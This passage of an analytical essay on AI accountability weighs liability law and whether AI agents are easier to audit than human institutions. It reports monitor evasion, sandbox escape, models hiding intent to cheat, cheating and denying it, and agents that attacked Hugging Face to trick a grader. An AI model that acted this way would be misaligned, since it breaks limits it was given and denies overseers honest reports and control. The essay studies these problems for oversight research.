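*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale harms from AI partly by who is accountable for them. Its first category, "diffusion of responsibility", covers technology for which no unified group is primarily accountable. In one of the paper's stories, employers use a free program to screen out applicants it rates as likely to be arrested. Some of those applicants cannot find work and start to steal. The police use the same program to decide whom to investigate, and the resulting arrests make its predictions look correct. The paper also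 puts the 2010 Flash Crash in this category, although investigators still disagree about how much a single large sale contributed to it.

One vendor made the mortgage agent, so it does not belong in that category. It fits better under "worse than expected", Critch and Russell's name for products that unintentionally cause harm. It is also not yet an agent-agnostic process, because another vendor's agent might have no tilt. It would become one if lenders always chose the agent that approved the most loans. A vendor that removed its agent's tilt would then lose customers to vendors that kept theirs, and replacing any single vendor would not help.

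Paul Christiano objected to the Production Web in a discussion of Critch's post. He asked why a well-aligned AI chief executive would not tell the company's board where things were heading, since the ending is bad for the owners too. Christiano considers an AI plainly misaligned if it keeps its owners satisfied from day to day while drifting away from what they really want. On that view, the story shows an ordinary failure to align an AI with its owner, and solving that problem would prevent most of the harm. He also doubted that competition would be strong enough to push people out. He estimated that someone who saved 95% of their income while others saved 99% would still have about half their original share of the world economy after it had grown 10,000-fold.

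Critch replied that the board would already have told the AI to check in less often, because meetings slowed the company down. The AI might warn that its decisions would become less aligned with the board's wishes, and the board would tell it to go ahead anyway. Each company's board would want the others to slow down, but they would fail to reach an agreement.

This dispute is partly about words, because Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and would call the AI imperfectly aligned. The practical question is whether researchers should focus on aligning each AI with its owner or on helping owners cooperate. Critch argues well that alignment alone may be insufficient. But in Critch's reply the boards receive a warning and ignore it, which makes the problem less illegible. Better records would not help people who already understand a problem but cannot agree to stop.

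Christiano's objection is weaker when the AI does not understand the process it is part of. He accepted that well-aligned AI systems might also fail to see a harmful process, but found it hard to say why they would. The mortgage example gives one reason, since the model cannot warn a lender about the scaffold's search rule if it has no information about that rule.

### Liability without finding the fault

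People may still correct unattributed faults if the law makes someone pay for the harm before anyone has found the cause. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person must show that the defendant was careless. Strict liability removes that requirement. The claimant usually still has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not which engineer or line of code was at fault. If a law treated inflated valuations as a defect, a lender could use human appraisals to prove that they were too high, and the vendor would then have a financial reason to search its own logs for the cause. Nissenbaum recommended strict liability for software partly to give producers a reason to take more care.

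Joint and several liability lets an injured party collect full damages from any one of the parties responsible. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, whose rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, when either rock alone would have broken it. Their measure gives each child a responsibility of 1/2, but under joint and several liability the bottle's owner can collect the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money. In the mortgage example, a lender could collect from the vendor, which would then have to recover part of the money from the data company. This could be hard on a vendor that contributed little to the harm, but it would stop the two companies from avoiding payment by blaming each other.

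Courts have sometimes gone further. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and nobody could tell whose shot hit his eye. The Supreme Court of California held both liable unless one could prove he did not cause the injury.

Background variation is a harder problem for the law. The tilt caused 5,000 of the 105,000 defaults in the mortgage example, so there is about a 4.8% chance that it caused any particular default. If each borrower had to prove that the tilt more likely than not caused their default, all of them would lose and the vendor would pay nothing. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer whose insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. If the neighbour catches a cold, there is a one-in-three chance that the spraying caused it. If the cold costs the neighbour $300, this suggests damages of $100. By the same reasoning,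 the vendor would pay 4.8% of the loss from every default. If the losses were of similar size, its total payment would match the harm it caused, although nobody would know which borrowers it had harmed.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, makes some things easier for claimants to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date, so as of 5 December 2026 it does not yet apply. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect or its causal link to the harm is likely. The court then presumes the defect or causal link, and the company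 can try to prove otherwise. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover the full amount from any of them.

The directive would not help with the mortgage agent, however. It compensates individuals, and lenders are companies. It also covers injury and damage to property or data, but not purely financial losses. Part of Matthias's gap remains too, because a company can escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states can restrict this defence. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence easier to prove in cases involving AI.

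These rules are a serious exception to the premise when people have noticed a harm but cannot find its source. They may even work against an agent-agnostic process, because any vendor that replaced the current one would face the same cost for a tilted agent. But victims have to notice a harm before they can sue, and they may not notice half a percentage point of extra defaults. A company can also insure itself and leave the fault in place if paying claims is cheaper than finding the fault.

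### Failures beyond one organisation's control

Even a company that wants to fix a fault may be unable to do so alone. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government published in August, warn that interactions between agents can cause failures "that no single organisation's controls can reach". The report divides uses of AI agents into three tiers according to how much governance the agents have in common:

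| Tier | Who sets the rules | Who can correct a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | That organisation |
| Federated governance | Several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment | Each organisation for its own agents, and all of them together for the shared rules |
| Open environments | No central authority | Often only many parties acting together, or whoever runs public infrastructure |

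The vendor can remove the scaffold's one-sided search for a second sale without anyone else's help. If the fault comes from combining its scaffold with the data company's price-sorted list, the two companies have to agree on the order of the results, or one has to adapt to the other. If buyers and sellers sent their own agents to bargain on the open internet, no contract would bind all of them.

For each risk, the report identifies who could act, and describes the gap where no existing body can. It deliberately makes no policy recommendations. Because it is an analytical framework, it does not show how often such failures happen. It also excludes cases where people break rules they agreed to, so a data company that secretly changed its sorting order would be outside its scope.

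The tiers describe what an organisation could control, which may be more than it controls in practice. OpenAI governed all the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but for weeks it failed to recognise what they were doing. Conversely, a law can make a company pay for failures it could not have prevented alone, which might push lenders to demand joint tests from the vendor and the data company before buying anything. But a victim of an agent on the open internet may not know who runs it, and so may have nobody to sue. Reid and colleagues list standards for identifying agents among the things still missing.

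## Whether AI-run systems are easier to audit than human institutions

Auditability is how well an outsider can establish what a system did and why. Laws that make companies pay for harm work better when auditability is high. AI agents seem easier to audit than people, because software can record everything it reads and does, while a loan officer's reasons may leave no trace. If they are, replacing loan officers with agents could make faults more legible, which would remove much of the reason to worry about illegible misalignment.

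### Five conditions for an audit

An audit of the mortgage agent would need five things.

1. Complete records, which cover every input and step that affected a loan.
2. Faithful records, which are true, including any reasons they give.
3. Replay, which means repeating a decision with one input changed, such as the order of the comparable sales, to see whether the outcome changes.
4. Access for outsiders to the records and to the system.
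5. Enough capacity to read everything in time to act on it.

An AI agent, a human official and a network of agents meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Condition | One AI agent | A human official | A network of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records | Software can log every input and action, but some reasoning stays unwritten | Files and emails, with few traces of conversations or thoughts | Each firm logs its own agents, and some messages may bypass the logs |
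| Faithful records | Logs of actions are usually accurate, stated reasons less so | Stated reasons can be wrong even when sincere | One agent's error can enter another's records |
| Replay | Possible while someone keeps the model and its inputs | Impossible, because people remember and change | Requires rerunning the whole network |
| Access for outsiders | The developer usually decides | Courts and inquiries can demand files and testimony | Depends on every firm involved |
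| Capacity to read it all | Hard for long tasks without AI help | Usually manageable | Impossible at large scale without AI help |

Courts can demand an AI company's logs, just as they can demand a human institution's records. But investigators can also ask an official follow-up questions about a decision. A fresh copy of a model questioned later has no memory of the decision, and its explanation may be made up.

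### The case for AI

Discrimination in hiring shows how hard it is to audit people. An employer can nearly always give a respectable reason for rejecting someone, and nobody can rerun the interview. In a 2004 experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with almost 5,000 invented résumés. Those with typically white names got about 50% more replies than those with typically black names. This method is similar to rerunning a hiring decision, but it can detect discrimination only across a group of employers, since any one employer's replies to a few résumés could be due to chance.

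*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. Whoever builds a hiring program has to specify what it should predict, which facts about applicants it may use and which past cases it learns from. An auditor can examine each of those choices. If a firm trained its program to predict managers' ratings instead of sales, for example, the program may have learned the managers' prejudices. The auditor can also change one detail of an application and see whether the score changes. The paper stresses that such audits would require laws that make firms keep the data and let others examine it.

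The argument fits a scoring program better than it fits an AI agent. The mortgage agent chooses some of its own inputs when it looks for a second comparable sale, and nobody specified exactly what each valuation should achieve. Replay still works if the vendor has kept the model and the data tool's outputs.

Psychologists have also found that people often misreport the reasons for their own choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. In a 2005 experiment on what is now called choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive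 of two photographed faces, then sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and many who missed one explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected.

An official's sincere explanation is therefore weak evidence, and so is a model's explanation. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a British government test cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. But AI has the advantage that an auditor can check its explanation. Nisbett and Wilson needed many shoppers to show that position mattered, whereas someone auditing the mortgage agent could present the same house a hundred times with the sales in different orders.

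AI agents' actions can leave an extensive record. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the company reconstructed some 17,600 agent actions within weeks, whereas many participants in the Challenger teleconference learned only years later what had happened at the other sites. But Hugging Face's logs could not show why the agents had attacked. The evidence about their motives came from OpenAI's transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

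### Whether written reasoning will stay informative

Many models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading this text can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than looking only at actions and answers. Human institutions have no comparable record. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, interviewed 25 experts for a report it published in May 2026. According to AISI's summary of the findings, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, existing oversight methods largely work well on current models but depend on properties that may not last.

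*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that by December some of those properties had weakened faster than expected in AISI's tests of new models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the main figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out its working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

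In another test, the researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The researchers used a pre-release version of the model with safeguards switched off. Because the models were following instructions, the tests show what they can do but not how often they hide things in ordinary use.

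OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links a model's ability to reason without writing to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Models that predicted text better could also do more reasoning without writing it down. If that pattern holds, ordinary progress will make written reasoning a less complete record of how models reason, even if nobody intends it. In March, OpenAI had found that models struggled to control what they wrote in their reasoning, which it called good news. The November study found that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can increase this control. Its researchers call unwritten reasoning and control over written reasoning imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but still expect monitoring to get harder.

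Developers can also damage the record through training. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model largely stopped stating this intention but kept cheating. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was largely solved. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several threats to written reasoning, including this kind of pressure and accidentally letting the reasoning affect a model's grades. OpenAI reported that it had made this mistake with several of its models. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough pressure on the reasoning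 would make models harder to monitor.

Further training may restore some of the monitorability that training removes. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's answer. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, and it helped in all three. But reasoning can predict an answer without having produced it, so an auditor would still want to check by replay.

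When models reason without writing it down, they partly lose their advantage over people in being easier to audit. A model that solves a 40-minute problem without writing anything leaves as little trace of its thinking as an official who works it out mentally, though an auditor can still log the model's actions and replay its decisions. But people have long experience of judging what other people are likely to do. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, argues in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026) that humans are complex too, but we know how to reason about the people we work with. Unwritten reasoning is therefore probably a bigger obstacle to auditing a model than to auditing a person.

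AISI warned in May that the loss could also go unnoticed, because developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a separate indicator for each of five links between a model's reasoning and a monitor that catches harm. If several indicators worsen at once, the earliest broken link shows where monitoring first failed.

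### Records from inside the model

Interpretability researchers hope to read a model's internal activity directly, which would provide evidence even about reasoning the model doesn't write down. Auditors have no comparable way to examine an official's thinking. Some simple interpretability tools are already in use, but Taylor (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, considers such methods too immature to make up for losses elsewhere.

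Researchers use more advanced tools experimentally to audit models, but Taylor does not think these tools are ready for broad use where safety depends on them. A reading of a model's internal activity can also be wrong, so an auditor would have to check whether it is accurate, as with other records.

### Replaying one agent and replaying many

An auditor can replay one agent's decision by restoring the model and everything it had read, changing one input and letting the model continue. Models choose their words partly at random, so the auditor has to do this many times and compare how often each outcome occurs. Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 incident this way, from chosen points and with edited evidence.

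The method fails when many agents interact, because each agent's output becomes another's input. If the auditor changes an early step, later agents would have received different inputs from the ones recorded.

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model that shows how much a small change in one agent can alter what a group does. Suppose 100 agents can see how many others have joined an attack. The first joins unprompted, the second joins once one other has, the third once two others have, and so on, until all 100 have joined. If only the second agent is changed, so that it also waits for two others, the first agent is the only one that joins.

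Replaying the second agent alone would not reveal this. If the auditor uses the final message board, where everyone else has joined, both the original and changed versions of the agent join. If the auditor restores the board as it was when only one agent had joined, the changed version waits, but the replay would not show how the other 98 would respond.

The auditor would have to rerun the whole population, and each rerun counts as one observation. Suppose a warning on the message board would cut the chance of an attack from 50% to 30%. Detecting that drop would take about 96 reruns with the warning and 96 without, by the rule of thumb *n* ≈ 16σ²/δ² (with σ² about 0.24 and δ at 0.2). With 1,200 agents in the population, each version would need over 115,000 agent runs. The auditor would also need a copy of every outside system the agents dealt with, including Hugging Face's servers as they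 were at the time.

Small groups of agents are much easier to rerun, as Anthropic did with the three agents that sabotaged each other's programs. But a small group may never behave the way a large one does, just as 100 agents in the example behave differently from one.

A network of agents cannot be rerun, but neither can a human institution, so on this condition the network is no worse than NASA. However, the network loses most of the advantage that a single agent has over a single official. The mortgage vendor could revalue one house within seconds, but nobody could replay five years of a city's house prices.

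### The METR and Redwood investigation

The most detailed outside look at a large group of misaligned agents is Wijk and colleagues' investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Two of the three investigators were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

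They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents' main aim was to learn how the test's automated grader worked so that they could trick it. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group. The agents had already found a way to work out the answers to their tasks, but believed the grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting those answers. Nobody could have learned what the agents believed, or why they joined the attack, from a log of their actions alone.

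The investigators' access was generous for the industry. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed what AI companies let customers see, found that OpenAI showed summaries of its models' reasoning rather than the raw text. The depth of access affected the findings. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit with a selected set of about 285 transcripts, and the investigators significantly revised their report after each later visit. Until the third visit, they thought a name that kept appearing on the board referred to a phase of a project, when it actually belonged to an agent that coordinated much of the cheating.

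OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed on its seven questions with the investigators. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company had investigated. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators state that they point out any redaction important to their conclusions. Some records were incomplete or unreliable. OpenAI had deactivated the main model after the incident, so the investigators could not query it. They could read the agents' reasons but could not test them by replaying a decision.

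METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. But Wijk and colleagues admit they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their judgement calls while drafting, although they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing invitations.

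### Using AI to read the records

Nobody could have read the transcripts unaided in the time available. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts contain nearly a billion words, which one person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years to finish. The investigators therefore had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of computing in six days.

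These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. For example, one described an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a Hugging Face project under an innocent description, without making clear that this was deceptive. The agents' reports came to over a thousand pages, so the investigators could check only part of them.

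GPT-5.6 Sol analyzed the attack but also accounted for about 5% of the agents in it, so its analysis was open to suspicion. The investigators saw no sign that the analysis was deliberately false, but they were not confident they would have noticed. Using a model from another company would reduce this risk, though models from different companies still miss some of the same problems.

Auditors can estimate how many faults an AI reader misses. AISI tested a monitor that detects cheating against examples that people had found by hand, and it treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. Another method compares two readers. Suppose one finds 80 faults in a set of transcripts, the other finds 60, and 48 faults appear in both sets. The second reader found 60% of the first reader's faults, so its 60 are probably about 60% of the total, which makes the total about 100. This assumes that the two readers'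 misses are independent. If there are another 50 faults that neither reader can recognise, the estimate will still be 100 and will omit a third of the faults.

Letting the agents act on what they read is riskier. Hochstein was responding to a proposal that AI agents should be the first to deal with failures in computer systems and call a person only when they get stuck. He expects this to work in many cases, but he worries about incidents in which the agents keep trying to fix something they don't understand and make it worse before anyone steps in. The people who take over would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done, perhaps while the agents were still interfering.

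This is a forecast, and Hochstein gives no example of it happening. But the mechanism is plausible, and it would damage the evidence as well as the system, because each attempted repair changes the state that an investigator would want to examine. Agents that can only read records may mislead an auditor, but they cannot damage the system or the evidence in this way. If agents can make repairs, their operator can save a copy of the system first.

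### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access similar to that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

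A month later, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Both arrangements should help with access, and permanent staff can learn how a company works before anything goes wrong. Wijk and colleagues had only six days to learn this. Permanent staff could also look for problems that the company has not noticed, whereas an outside investigator can start only after someone has recognised an incident, which can take a long time. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) reports that independent researchers only recently discovered that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a service for sharing software, in May.

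Unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, these evaluators depend on agreements with the companies they examine. Even legal powers may not ensure tough supervision. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised banks before the financial crisis and reported that its staff had been too deferential to them. Evaluators who work beside a company's employees every day may become deferential too, especially since they need the company's cooperation.

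Embedded evaluators also have access only to the company that hosts them. If the mortgage agent ran on one of Anthropic's models, METR's staff at Anthropic could examine how the company trained the model, but they would not see the vendor's scaffold or the lenders' records of which borrowers stopped paying.
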